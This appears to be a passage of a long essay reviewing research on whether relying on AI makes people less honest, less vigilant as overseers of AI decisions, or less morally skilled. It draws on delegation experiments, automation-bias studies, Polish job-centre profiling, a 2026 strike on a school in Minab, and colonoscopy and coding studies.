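When participants made the decision, they behaved much the same whether a machine or another person could correct them. When they could correct a machine, they took advantage of its bad decisions instead of correcting them. Krügel and colleagues conclude that a human in the loop may be a poor moral safeguard, and that it might be better for the human to decide and the machine to correct.

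The participants benefited from the decisions they failed to correct. The caseworker earns nothing when the system wrongly suspends a family, so she has less reason to let its mistakes stand. But leaving a flag alone saves her a phone call and may please a supervisor with a target to meet. She can also easily excuse it by telling herself that she didn't suspend anyone. We need separate evidence to know whether overseers with nothing to gain also feel less responsible and check less.

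Involving a machine in a decision may not protect people from blame. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), observers who read about morally bad outcomes held a person more responsible if that person had worked with an AI rather than another human. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people punished selfish behaviour about equally whether the advice to act that way came from an AI or a human. However, Hüholt and Szech cite an experiment by Feier and colleagues in which people received less punishment for a bad outcome if they had delegated the task to a machine rather than to a human.

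Work by Dong and Bocian may explain how people can feel excused when others don't excuse them. People assigned more responsibility to an AI for a joint decision when they had made the decision with it themselves than when someone else had. A caseworker could therefore sincerely think that the system stopped a family's payments, while her colleagues think that she did.

### Avoiding a motive or losing it

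These experiments give good evidence that some ways of delegating to a machine lead people to behave less honestly, and weaker evidence that they lead people to behave less generously. They don't show that anyone's moral motives have weakened. The studies of AI delegation measured what people did while the machine was available, but didn't compare how the same people behaved without it before and after a long period of delegating. Hüholt and Szech call their findings a "momentary snapshot".

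Some of the results suggest that participants still had moral motives. Moral wiggle room is useful only to people who still want to think of themselves as decent. Someone who no longer cared about honesty wouldn't need a dial to cheat, and someone happy to look mean wouldn't spend extra time getting ChatGPT to deliver a small gift. In both the die-roll and tax experiments with written instructions, 74% of participants said afterwards that they would rather do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated.

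Repeated avoidance could still lead to a more lasting change. A person who persuades herself once that the AI is a good moral judge may find it easier to hand over the next decision, and after a year she may no longer notice that there is a decision to make. Or people might become uneasy about handing over their decisions and start making them again. Experiments that last an hour can't show which of these happens.

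An increase in delegation over time wouldn't show that people are becoming less moral, either. Bartling and Fischbacher had some of their students play the game with punishment ten times, and the share who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. The students may have been just as selfish throughout and only learned that delegating paid well, since those who received the unfair share went on punishing the delegate. Terrucha and Köbis likewise found that people were more likely to delegate again if it had earned them more money.

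Suppose researchers tested for a lasting effect by measuring people's honesty in the die-roll task, having them use the profit dial every week for three months, and then taking the dial away. These invented figures illustrate possible outcomes.

| What happened to the participants | Honest alone, before | Honest with the dial | Honest alone, the next day | Honest alone, two months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
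| The dial gave them a temporary excuse | 95% | 15% | 95% | 95% |
| A habit carried over and then faded | 95% | 15% | 80% | 95% |
| Their honesty weakened for longer | 95% | 15% | 80% | 80% |

Even the result in the last row wouldn't prove that people cared less about honesty. After three months, they might have concluded that the experimenters didn't mind a few false reports, much as the parents in Haifa may have learned that nothing worse than a fine would happen to them. So the researchers should also give them a different task, run by someone else, such as declaring income for a tax that goes to charity. If people who had used the dial declared less than people who had reported rolls themselves, the change would have spread beyond the original game.

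A person could also stay honest when acting alone but increasingly choose to let AI act for her. Her motives would be intact, but she would have fewer occasions to act on them. Studies that only test people without AI would miss this, so researchers should also record how often people choose to use it. It makes little difference to a claimant whether an official who might have helped has stopped caring or always leaves the decision to AI.

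Finally, a society could become less moral without any individual changing. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* gives a theoretical example. Pairs of strangers choose whether to cooperate or to defect, which means taking advantage of the other. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Selfish people always defect. Others are *conditional cooperators*, who value mutual cooperation for its own sake, say by an extra 3. With these numbers, they cooperate if they think the other person is at least 50% likely to do the same.

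In the model, if only 40% of people are conditional cooperators and nobody can tell who they are, everyone defects. If they can visibly act through an AI that is unable to defect, other conditional cooperators will cooperate with them, so the AI improves behaviour at first. But selfish people can also see the commitment, and they earn more by defecting against people who have made it. Whichever type earns more becomes more common over time, so conditional cooperators become rarer until nobody wants the moral AI. This outcome depends on people having to deal with whoever they meet. If they can refuse partners whose AI is free to defect, conditional cooperators can avoid being exploited, though the model doesn't guarantee it.

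In this model, each person's preferences stay fixed during their dealings with others, but the mix of people changes. Surveys taken before and after the AI arrived would find a drop in willingness to cooperate, and researchers might easily conclude that the AI had made individuals more selfish. They could distinguish the two explanations only by following the same people over time.

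## Do human overseers feel less responsible and check less?

Unlike many people in the delegation experiments, the caseworker doesn't profit from the system's mistakes. Overseers like her might still feel less responsible for what the system does and check it less. Researchers have mostly studied these two effects in separate experiments, so it's hard to tell whether one causes the other.

### One option or several

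In *Don't blame me*, Faas and colleagues had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each watched ten 40-second flight videos. In each video, an alarm signalled a problem, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and the screen listed six possible actions. The overseer had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all.

A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. In the first nine flights, the right action was always available. In the last flight, every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced at least one crash. The participants then rated how responsible they felt.

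Overseers with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, but they also made better decisions, which made flights safer. The other three groups didn't clearly differ in how responsible they felt, and cutting the list from six actions to two made no measurable difference to accuracy.

The people with one action had good reason to feel that way. They could press the remaining button or do nothing, and participants in all groups did nothing in fewer than 2% of decisions. Those with one action also reported that they understood less about the crash and, correctly, that they had less influence on it.

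It is puzzling that the people with more options felt more responsible, since none of their actions would have prevented the last crash either. Presumably they thought another button might have worked. If they had that crash in mind when they answered, their sense of responsibility came from appearing to have a choice. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer overseers "pseudo-choices", and this result suggests that doing so could make overseers feel more responsible.

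It isn't clear whether participants shifted the responsibility they no longer felt to the AI. The abstract reports no change in how responsible they thought the AI was, but the results section reports a significant difference between people with one action and people with six. With only about 70 people per group, the study also could have missed a small drop in felt responsibility between six actions and two. The participants were novices, and no real drones were at risk.

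The caseworker has two real options, because dismissing a flag keeps a family's payments going. Judging by this experiment, she would probably still feel responsible. She might not if a supervisor had to sign every dismissal and never did. But we can't tell from the experiment how carefully she would read the files, because the researchers asked about responsibility only after the work was over.

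### Why a conscientious person might stop checking

Felt responsibility is only one of the things that could affect whether someone checks. As an illustration, suppose the caseworker checks a flag whenever

r × p × d × H > c

- r is the share of responsibility she feels for the outcome, from 0 to 1.
- p is the chance, as she sees it, that the AI is wrong.
- d is the chance that a check would catch the error.
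- H is how bad the harm would be.
- c is what the check costs her in time and trouble, on the same scale as H.

Let r = 1, p = 0.02, d = 0.5, H = 1,000 and c = 6. These invented numbers illustrate how easily different causes can produce the same behaviour.

| What changes | Value of checking | Cost of checking | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| She feels half as responsible (r = 0.5) | 5 | 6 | No |
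| The AI makes half as many mistakes (p = 0.01) | 5 | 6 | No |
| The file tells her less, so she catches half as many errors (d = 0.25) | 5 | 6 | No |
| Her caseload grows, so each check costs twice as much (c = 12) | 10 | 12 | No |

The number of documents the overseer opens falls just as sharply in all four cases, but she feels less responsible in only one. She would also stop checking if she came to care half as much about claimants, because H would then matter half as much to her. A drop in checking therefore doesn't show by itself that anyone's moral motives have weakened.

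Checking less can do harm even when the overseer's motives are intact. She gets about 200 flags a week. If the AI is wrong about 1% of them, two honest families a week lose their payments, and checking every file would prevent one of those losses. She may be right that no single check is worth the trouble to her, but a check that saves a family's payments is worth it to that family.

Researchers could find out more by gradually increasing the burden of a check, for instance by adding a delay before each document opens. With the original numbers, a caseworker who feels fully responsible keeps checking until the burden reaches 10, while one who feels half responsible stops at 5. If a caseworker stops earlier than she used to, and her beliefs about p and d haven't changed, she feels less responsible or cares less. Most experiments on oversight change how good the AI is, what it shows people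 or how much they earn, and record how often people follow it, so they don't measure how much burden people accept before they stop checking.

### Recruiters with a better algorithm

The best-known experiment on AI quality and effort, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, predates today's language models. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and select the candidates who were good at mathematics. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each candidate's actual score. Some recruiters worked alone. The others got advice from an algorithm that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. They knew how accurate their algorithm was, practised before the scored part began, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

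Recruiters with the 85% accurate algorithm followed its advice more often and spent less time on each application than those with the 75% accurate one. Recruiters were randomly assigned to an algorithm, so the two groups should have cared equally about doing a good job. They differed in the algorithm's error rate, p, which was 0.15 for the first group and 0.25 for the second. This is good evidence that people check less when they expect fewer errors, but it gives no reason to think that their motives changed.

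Dell'Acqua also argues that a better algorithm can lead to worse decisions. In his model, a recruiter can make an effort to find out for certain whether a candidate is good. Suppose she values a correct decision at 1 and avoiding the effort at 0.2. If the algorithm leaves her 70% sure, checking gains her 0.3, so she checks and decides correctly. If a better algorithm leaves her 85% sure, checking would gain her only 0.15, so she accepts the advice and is wrong 15% of the time.

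The experiment supports this less well than its title suggests. When Dell'Acqua counted right and wrong decisions, the two groups didn't differ significantly. The group with the weaker algorithm did significantly better only when he weighted each decision by the recruiter's confidence. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the published results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time alone, 75.4% with the weaker algorithm and 74.4% with the better one. The better algorithm alone would have been right 85% of the time.

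The recruiters who supposedly stopped paying attention would have done better to accept all of the AI's recommendations. In the model, effort leads to the right answer, but recruiters who relied entirely on their own effort got more than a quarter of the answers wrong. Checking more carefully helps only when the person checking can tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

Collins also notes that the recruiters read that one algorithm had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". This wording might have influenced them more than the percentages did. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the results for time and effort.

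More experienced recruiters were more willing to overrule both algorithms, so they did better than their colleagues with the 75% algorithm and worse with the perfect one. An agency that wants sceptical overseers should expect them to overrule some correct decisions too.

### Paying people to check

If people stop checking because it isn't worth the effort, an agency might try paying them to check. In their experiment with distorted images, Holstein and colleagues tested two such bonuses for correct answers that people reached without the AI.

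| Group | Accepted the AI's answer without trying | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 51% | 64.3% |
| Fixed bonus | 13% | 63.2% |
| Bonus only where the AI was unsure | 20% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses greatly changed people's behaviour but barely changed their accuracy. One reason is that participants got around the fixed bonus by choosing to solve an image themselves, then entering the answer the AI had already shown them. Holstein and colleagues recorded this pattern at a rate of 45% under the fixed bonus and 17% without a bonus. Some of these participants must have really agreed with the AI, but others wrote that they did it for the money.

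The targeted bonus worked better on images that people usually judge more accurately than the AI, where accuracy rose from about 50% to 57%. It also made the task more mentally demanding, and participants got through fewer images in the five minutes allowed.

The fixed bonus shows why a benefits office should be careful about what it measures. If the agency rewarded the caseworker for opening files, she could open every one without reading any, and her log would look like a diligent overseer's.

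*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied a task closer to real oversight. Some people judged the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models unaided, while others had help from a fact-checking AI. The main comparison covers 280 sentences on which this AI had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time.

The type of help made a large difference. On sentences where the AI's verdict was wrong, people who saw only its search results and selected quotations did about as well as people without help (64% correct against 61.5%). People who saw its reasoning and verdicts did significantly worse on those sentences than people without help. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, because similar people did better alone. When the AI was correct, however, the people who saw everything did best, with 86% correct.

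The researchers then offered new groups a bonus equal to an hour's pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right.

| Help from the AI | Correct without a bonus | Correct with a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 72.4% |

Neither change was statistically significant. With the bonus, the advantage of having the AI's evidence shrank from 6 points to 3.5 and was no longer significant. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them.

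With the bonus, people took longer over each sentence, and those without help did better on the sentences that the AI got wrong (67.1% against 61.4%). The money seems to have increased effort, but for people who had already seen a persuasive wrong verdict, the extra effort didn't make up for its influence. In terms of the checking rule, the bonus gave them more reason to check without clearly improving d, their chance of catching an error.

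There is no sign that the bonus made people care less about fact-checking the AI. The instructions explained why this checking matters for safety, in the hope that people would care about it for its own sake. With a bonus, accuracy did not fall significantly in any group, and people worked more slowly. A loss of motivation could still have cancelled out part of the gain. The comparison is also a little less reliable because the researchers ran the assisted groups with a bonus a week after the others.

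Practice didn't protect people from over-reliance either. When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters later, those working alone had improved from 75% to 83% across the full set of sentences. On the hard sentences, raters scored 74% without help but 70% when they saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and stated confidence.

Being watched can change how much people rely on AI, even without a bonus. In an experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI recommendations when a human-resources evaluator could see how much they did so, apparently because they worried about how they looked. The drop was equivalent to overruling 14% of the recommendations that other workers had accepted. A caseworker might therefore dismiss more flags under a manager who admires independence, or fewer under one who admires consistency, without caring any more or less about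 claimants.

### Who opens the explanation?

Checking a moral decision often means asking for the reasons behind it. Hüholt's Karlsruhe dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains* (2026), reports two experiments, run with three colleagues, on whether people want to know those reasons. Participants read about a self-driving car that couldn't avoid an accident. The car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians in the moral version, but could only damage property in the neutral one.

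The participants said what they would do, saw what the AI had decided, and could then click to read an explanation. The explanation was free, and they had to wait a minute and a half whether or not they clicked.

| Experiment | Participants | Opened the explanation, neutral version | Opened the explanation, moral version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 393 | 88% | 85% |
| Second | 492 | 85% | 86% |

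So people don't seem to avoid an AI's reasons just because lives are at stake. But in the moral version of the second experiment, they expected to feel more discomfort when reading the explanation (4.1 on a seven-point scale, against 2.4 in the neutral version) and were more inclined to defend their own judgement.

That defensiveness could be a problem for oversight. People who reported more of it were less likely to open the explanation, while people who said they wanted an accurate understanding were more likely to. The link with defensiveness looked stronger when the AI had disagreed with them, but the difference was not statistically significant. These findings are correlations, since the experimenters measured defensiveness but did not manipulate it.

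Hüholt's second experiment didn't replicate a sign from the first that people might avoid explanations that challenge their values. In the first experiment, people who disagreed with the AI opened the explanation less often in the moral version (77%) than in the neutral one (91%). But far more people had agreed with the AI in the moral version, which made the comparison uneven. When Hüholt balanced agreement in the second experiment, people who disagreed with the AI opened the explanation 87% of the time in the moral version and 91% in the neutral one.

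In the neutral version of the second experiment, people were less curious when the AI agreed with them, and 79% of them opened the explanation. This makes sense if people use explanations mainly to resolve a surprise. It also means an overseer is least likely to look into an error she would have made herself.

The high rates are weaker evidence about a busy office, because participants in the experiment couldn't finish sooner by skipping the explanation, while the caseworker with forty files could. Participants may also have opened an explanation without examining it, and they had no power to change what the car did.

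### Job centres in Poland

Polish job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and human rights, a clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers into a computer, which scored each answer from 0 to 8. The total determined the person's profile, which determined what help they could apply for. Clerks could overrule the result, but they accepted it in 99.4% of cases.

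It's hard to tell from that number whether the clerks had stopped exercising judgement, because we don't know how often the algorithm was wrong. If 10% of the profiles were wrong, the clerks corrected at most 6 in every 100 errors, but if 1% were wrong, they could have corrected more than half. There is also no record of how the same clerks treated similar people before 2014, so we can't check whether they became less attentive.

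Lack of authority is a strong rival explanation. The rules made it difficult to change a person's category, according to HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin. A clerk who spots a mistake but can't easily correct it has little reason to look for the next one. In the checking rule, this has the same effect as a low d, because catching an error helps nobody if she can't reverse it.

The clerks were probably also under pressure not to disagree with the algorithm. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person* reports that supporters presented the system as a way to standardise assessments across the country and spend money more efficiently. From that point of view, a clerk who made many exceptions was bringing back the inconsistency that the algorithm was supposed to remove. She might reasonably have concluded that her managers wanted few overrides.

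The override rate may also miss some of the judgement that clerks exercised. Clerks conducted the interview that produced the score, and HIIG reports that unemployed people tried to game the system. A sympathetic clerk could have helped someone choose an answer that produced the profile the clerk wanted, so that no override was needed. Nobody knows how often this happened, but an agency that counts only overrides would record that this clerk always accepted the computer's profile.

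Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights organisation, studied the system using statistics from 100 job centres and interviews with officials and unemployed people. It recommended giving people a right to appeal against their profile. An appeal would help whether the clerks lacked power, time or interest, which may be why the recommendation is safer than any claim about what the clerks felt.

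### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the opening day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the US airstrike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The article also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven, the US military's AI-enabled targeting system, had recommended the site as a target.

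Public evidence doesn't establish that the Iran school strike was an extreme case of an overseer approving a machine's mistake without properly checking it. The military opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The Pentagon still hadn't released its findings by 26 November, Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

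Most of what is known about the inquiry comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg. According to Erfan's summary in a partisan newsletter, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), they listed four causes, which were flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The newsletter's headline mentions only AI. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

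David Petraeus, a retired US general, has said he believes a human made the final decision. He may well be right, but we would also need to know what this person saw, how long they had to decide, and whether they could have delayed the strike.

If the images were out of date, for instance, a careful officer could have studied them closely and still not known what stood on the site that morning. The error would then have come from the information, and feeling more responsible would have helped only if it had led the officer to ask for newer images.

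Workload could also explain a good deal. Newsweek reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half. Many teams worked at once, so no individual had to decide that quickly. But Erfan writes that the military had cut back its office for protecting civilians, whose staff might have been the most likely to object, and those cuts would have left fewer people to examine each target.

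Newsweek also mentions ignored warnings. If that is accurate, somebody was vigilant and felt responsible enough to speak up, and the failure happened afterwards, when the organisation didn't act. An experiment that measured only whether individuals check would miss this kind of failure.

Officers may still have cared less, or felt less responsible, because a machine had proposed the target, but the reported facts can be explained without this. The Polish clerks could have been strongly motivated and still changed very few profiles, and the same is true of officers who had poor images, little time or superiors who didn't listen. In both cases, there is better evidence for these practical obstacles than for a loss of moral motivation.

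*U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. A second system may well catch errors that tired people miss, but it also gives the officer who signs off a new reason to think the target has already been checked. That would lower p, perhaps rightly, and could also lower r.

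## Does relying on AI weaken moral judgement as a skill?

An overseer with plenty of time, good information and full authority can still miss a wrongful suspension if she never learned what to look for. The recruit who joined the benefits office after the AI system arrived may be in this position. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013) warned that automation could leave a whole profession in the same position, a process she called *moral deskilling*.

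### Practice and feedback

Vallor starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues by practising them. A beginner learns honesty by copying someone honest. After years of telling the truth, she also learns whom to tell, when, and how much. Good intentions can't replace this know-how, since a well-meaning person can still tell the truth cruelly or to the wrong people. The know-how isn't enough for virtue either, because someone can know exactly what she should do and not do it.

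People build moral skill by making decisions repeatedly, learning from their mistakes and taking correction from those who already have the skill. When a machine takes over the decisions, people lose these chances to learn, so newcomers may never acquire the skill and experienced people may lose it. *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (Vallor, 2015) extended this argument from the military, Vallor's main example, to new media and social robots.

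She doesn't think keeping a human in charge solves the problem. A person must be good at making a kind of decision to be fit to overrule one, and approving a machine's decisions is much narrower practice than making them. Some weapon systems already gave operators only a fraction of a second to veto an attack. The first people to oversee a new system have usually learned the job without it, so a benefits office might not notice a problem until they retire.

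*Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, a research proposal from the Australian National University, describes how people can also lose skill because AI systems often give verdicts without reasons and people tend to defer to them. If an AI replaced a high court and announced only who had won, lawyers would learn to predict its rulings instead of thinking through the arguments, and their legal reasoning would suffer. Similarly, a caseworker who learns that fraud scores above 0.8 are usually right gets practice mostly in predicting the system.

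Vallor doesn't claim that automation always has this effect, and she treats the effect of each technology as something to find out. Computers freed many office workers from filing and copying to do more demanding work. AI could even build moral skill, for example by showing soldiers more of what matters morally on a battlefield or giving them feedback on their patterns of restraint. *Carebots and Caregivers* (Vallor, 2011) took a similar view of care robots, which might deprive people of the chance to care for others or help them keep doing it. A son who no longer has to lift his father out of bed may have more patience for talking to him, or he may visit less. But in 2015 Vallor judged that market and cultural forces were not pushing technology towards the better outcomes.

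Moral deskilling can also happen without AI. Vallor notes that armies can replace judgement with decision trees and legal templates. If the caseworker's agency already made her follow a rigid checklist, the AI system may have taken away little of her practice in moral judgement.

### What a reviewer still practises

A person who only reviews AI output may keep practising some parts of moral skill and not others.

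| Part of the skill | The caseworker judging alone | The caseworker reviewing forty flags a day |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Chooses what to read and what to ask | Starts from the facts that the system picked out |
| Weighing | Compares the possible harms in every case | Compares them only when she doubts a flag |
| Acting | Rings the claimant, decides and explains | Accepts the flag, or dismisses it and defends doing so |

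The caseworker's ability to notice what matters probably suffers most. The screen shows her a £900 deposit, but she has to wonder for herself whether there was a funeral. She also sees only the claims that the system flags. A widow who claims less than she is entitled to will never trigger a fraud alert, so the caseworker gets no practice at spotting people who need help and haven't asked for it.

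How much weighing she does depends on the system's design. If she doubts two flags a day, she weighs only those two cases, where she might once have weighed five. But if the system settled the simple cases and sent her only the hard ones, she could do more weighing than before. That might suit her better than it would suit the recruit, because people build expertise on simple cases, as the Australian National University proposal points out.

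The fraud score could make her better or worse at acting on her judgement. She gets less practice at awkward phone calls, but dismissing an official score may take more courage than closing a file that only she has read. If she dismisses scores every week, she may get better at standing up to her supervisor.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) raises the worry that people will always hand over the same narrow skill first. It offers no sure remedy, because a system that frees up a lot of attention often deserves priority. But it suggests that people who lose technical skills might develop humanistic ones instead. A benefits office, for example, might first hand over reading bank statements, which is slow work that software does well. But a caseworker often discovers a family's hardship by reading its bank statements, so she can't easily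 give up the technical task and keep the humane one.

### Moral practice outside the job

People also practise moral judgement in the rest of their lives. The caseworker settles quarrels between her children, breaks bad news to friends and decides whether to cover for a colleague. Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, makes this point central to his criticism of Vallor. He thinks her argument works only if military virtue is unlike any other virtue, so that soldiers can learn it only in war. If courage in battle is a form of ordinary courage, soldiers already have most of what they need and only have to learn how it applies in war.

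Hovd tests this on an example that Vallor herself uses. In March 1968, American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people in the Vietnamese village of Son My, in the My Lai massacre. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot supporting the operation, realised what was happening and landed between the advancing troops and the fleeing villagers. To explain why he intervened, Hovd draws on a biography and points to Thompson's family, which valued integrity and denounced the racism around them in Georgia, and to his years in the Boy Scouts and the Episcopal church. He adds that the average modern soldier sees too little combat to build a virtue from nothing, and that if people could learn to judge war only by fighting, it would be hard to justify civilian control of the military.

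One biography can't show how much of Thompson's judgement came from his upbringing and how much from his service. Presumably some of the men doing the killing had also been to church and had strict parents.

Rebera and Wood (2025) argue that drone pilots in Ukraine still exercise martial virtues, which suggests that soldiers can practise these virtues without being physically present. But drone pilots can still make the moral decisions themselves, so this is weaker evidence about people who only approve a machine's choices.

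Life outside work probably protects the parts of moral skill that are the same everywhere. Bringing up children may teach the caseworker patience and fairness, but it won't teach her that a sister's loan can look like undeclared wages. Hovd would call that knowledge practical skill or awareness of the situation, and he doesn't count lacking it as an inability to recognise right and wrong. The distinction makes little difference to the claimant, since a kind and fair reviewer who doesn't recognise the loan will still let the payments stop. Hovd's objection therefore narrows Vallor's claim. AI is unlikely to leave caseworkers without a conscience, but it could leave them less able to see when their office is treating someone badly.

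### Deskilled institutions

Hovd keeps the idea of moral deskilling but thinks the greater danger lies in how technology changes institutions. What people can do depends on their surroundings as well as their own abilities. In 2001, the American basketball league, the NBA, allowed zone defence again to offset the physical dominance of Shaquille O'Neal. O'Neal was as strong as before, but his strength counted for less. In the same way, a new technology can change an institution so much that its members' moral judgement no longer fits what the institution does.

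Hovd's main example is the American drone campaign against the Taliban and Al-Qaeda. Officials defended it by pointing out that the United States had used airstrikes against enemy leaders since the Second World War. But drones made strikes much cheaper, so the military could carry out many more, and whole communities had to live under the threat of attack. Someone judging one strike at a time could easily overlook that harm. Hovd therefore thinks military leaders are more likely to be out of their depth than the average operator.

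Something similar could happen with benefit suspensions. Each one might look reasonable to the caseworker who reviews it, while hundreds across a city together overwhelm food banks. Reviewing more individual files would not teach her to see this.

Hovd also thinks that moving moral knowledge from professionals' heads into rules and software is mostly harmless, as long as the institution keeps that knowledge. A fraud system that automatically included a question about family loans might protect more people than a caseworker who usually remembers to ask.

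Vallor could reply that an institution still needs people who can tell when its rules don't fit. She argues that neither good rules of engagement nor a commitment to human values will prevent disaster if nobody can apply them with skill. My Lai supports this, because Thompson used his own judgement to resist a massacre that the soldiers around him were committing. Software that contains everything caseworkers have learned about bank deposits will also become outdated, and somebody has to notice when it does.

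But an institution may need only a few highly skilled people like this, as long as they see enough cases and have the power to change the system. The Australian National University proposal accepts that a society can keep its moral competence without humans making every moral decision.

Vallor has another reply that doesn't depend on results. She compares moral skill to craftsmanship. She thinks it would be sad if no human could make beautiful and useful objects, even if machines could make them all, and that losing moral skill would be far worse. Experiments can't settle whether she is right, but they can test whether relying on AI causes people to lose moral skill.

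### Doctors working without the AI

Some of the closest measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without AI before and after four Polish centres started using such a system in late 2021. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*.

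All of these doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they weren't still learning the basics. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News, in remarks carried by The Hospitalist, that the drop appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors.

Once the AI was in use, the centres randomly assigned procedures to be done with or without it. This stopped doctors from choosing which patients to examine unaided, but it couldn't make the later patients comparable with the earlier ones. If later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors were busier by then, the detection rate could have fallen anyway. The data also ended in March 2022, only a few months after the AI arrived. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, classes such before-and-after studies as evidence that can suggest a hypothesis but not establish it.

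*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no clear loss of skill among thirteen doctors in Norway. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
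|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the two periods without AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The harm may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI.

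This would make sense if the Polish doctors had changed how they searched rather than forgotten what an adenoma looks like. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they used AI. Doctors who get used to waiting for the computer to mark a spot might also search less when they work without it, which would be a loss of vigilance more than skill.

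The Norwegian trial still doesn't rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are statistically compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. The trial also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, which a less attentive doctor might be especially likely to miss. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase than in the first, which could have hidden some loss of skill, and three of the seven performed no more than 25 procedures in the last phase. Okumura and colleagues, cited in the trial report, found no decline in unaided detection over three years, but their doctors may also have been improving for other reasons.

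### Learning with AI from the start

Unlike these doctors, the recruit has no old skill to lose. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI affects people learning something new. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who had used the programming language Python at least weekly for a year. The engineers had to learn Trio, a Python library none of them knew. According to InfoQ (2026), one group had an AI assistant and the other did not, and both completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz.

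Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the unaided group 67%. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the unaided group's score, though some articles call it a 17% drop. Using AI didn't make people significantly faster on average.

According to The Decoder, the engineers without AI ran into more errors, which apparently helped them understand the library. This is close to what Vallor means by practice with feedback. A programmer who makes a mistake soon gets an error message and has to work out what went wrong, but she misses this practice if the AI writes working code for her.

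Within the AI group, people who asked the assistant about concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But the engineers chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with, so the gap doesn't show that AI is harmless when people ask it the right questions. The quiz also measured what people had learned in a short exercise, and someone who needed Trio for work might catch up within a week.

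### Applying these results to moral judgement

Feedback on moral decisions is often much worse than in medicine or programming, where a laboratory can confirm an adenoma and a broken program usually fails visibly. Suppose the caseworker, judging alone, wrongly suspends twenty honest people in a year. Perhaps five appeal to another office, and she hears about one. After ten years she may be far more confident than she was after two, but not much better at judging cases.

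If so, she may have lost less by using the AI system than Vallor's argument implies, because people don't learn much from practice without feedback and can even learn the wrong lesson. A caseworker who becomes suspicious of claimants from one neighbourhood may never find out that she is mistaken. But poor feedback would also make any decline in her judgement harder to notice. A hospital can see when a doctor's detection rate falls, but a benefits office has no similar measure of moral judgement.

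Some evidence suggests that moral skill improves with practice. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) reports better moral reasoning among participants in three pilot studies of structured exercises. Vallor doubts that simulations carry enough moral weight to produce real virtue, but they might still teach people what to look for.

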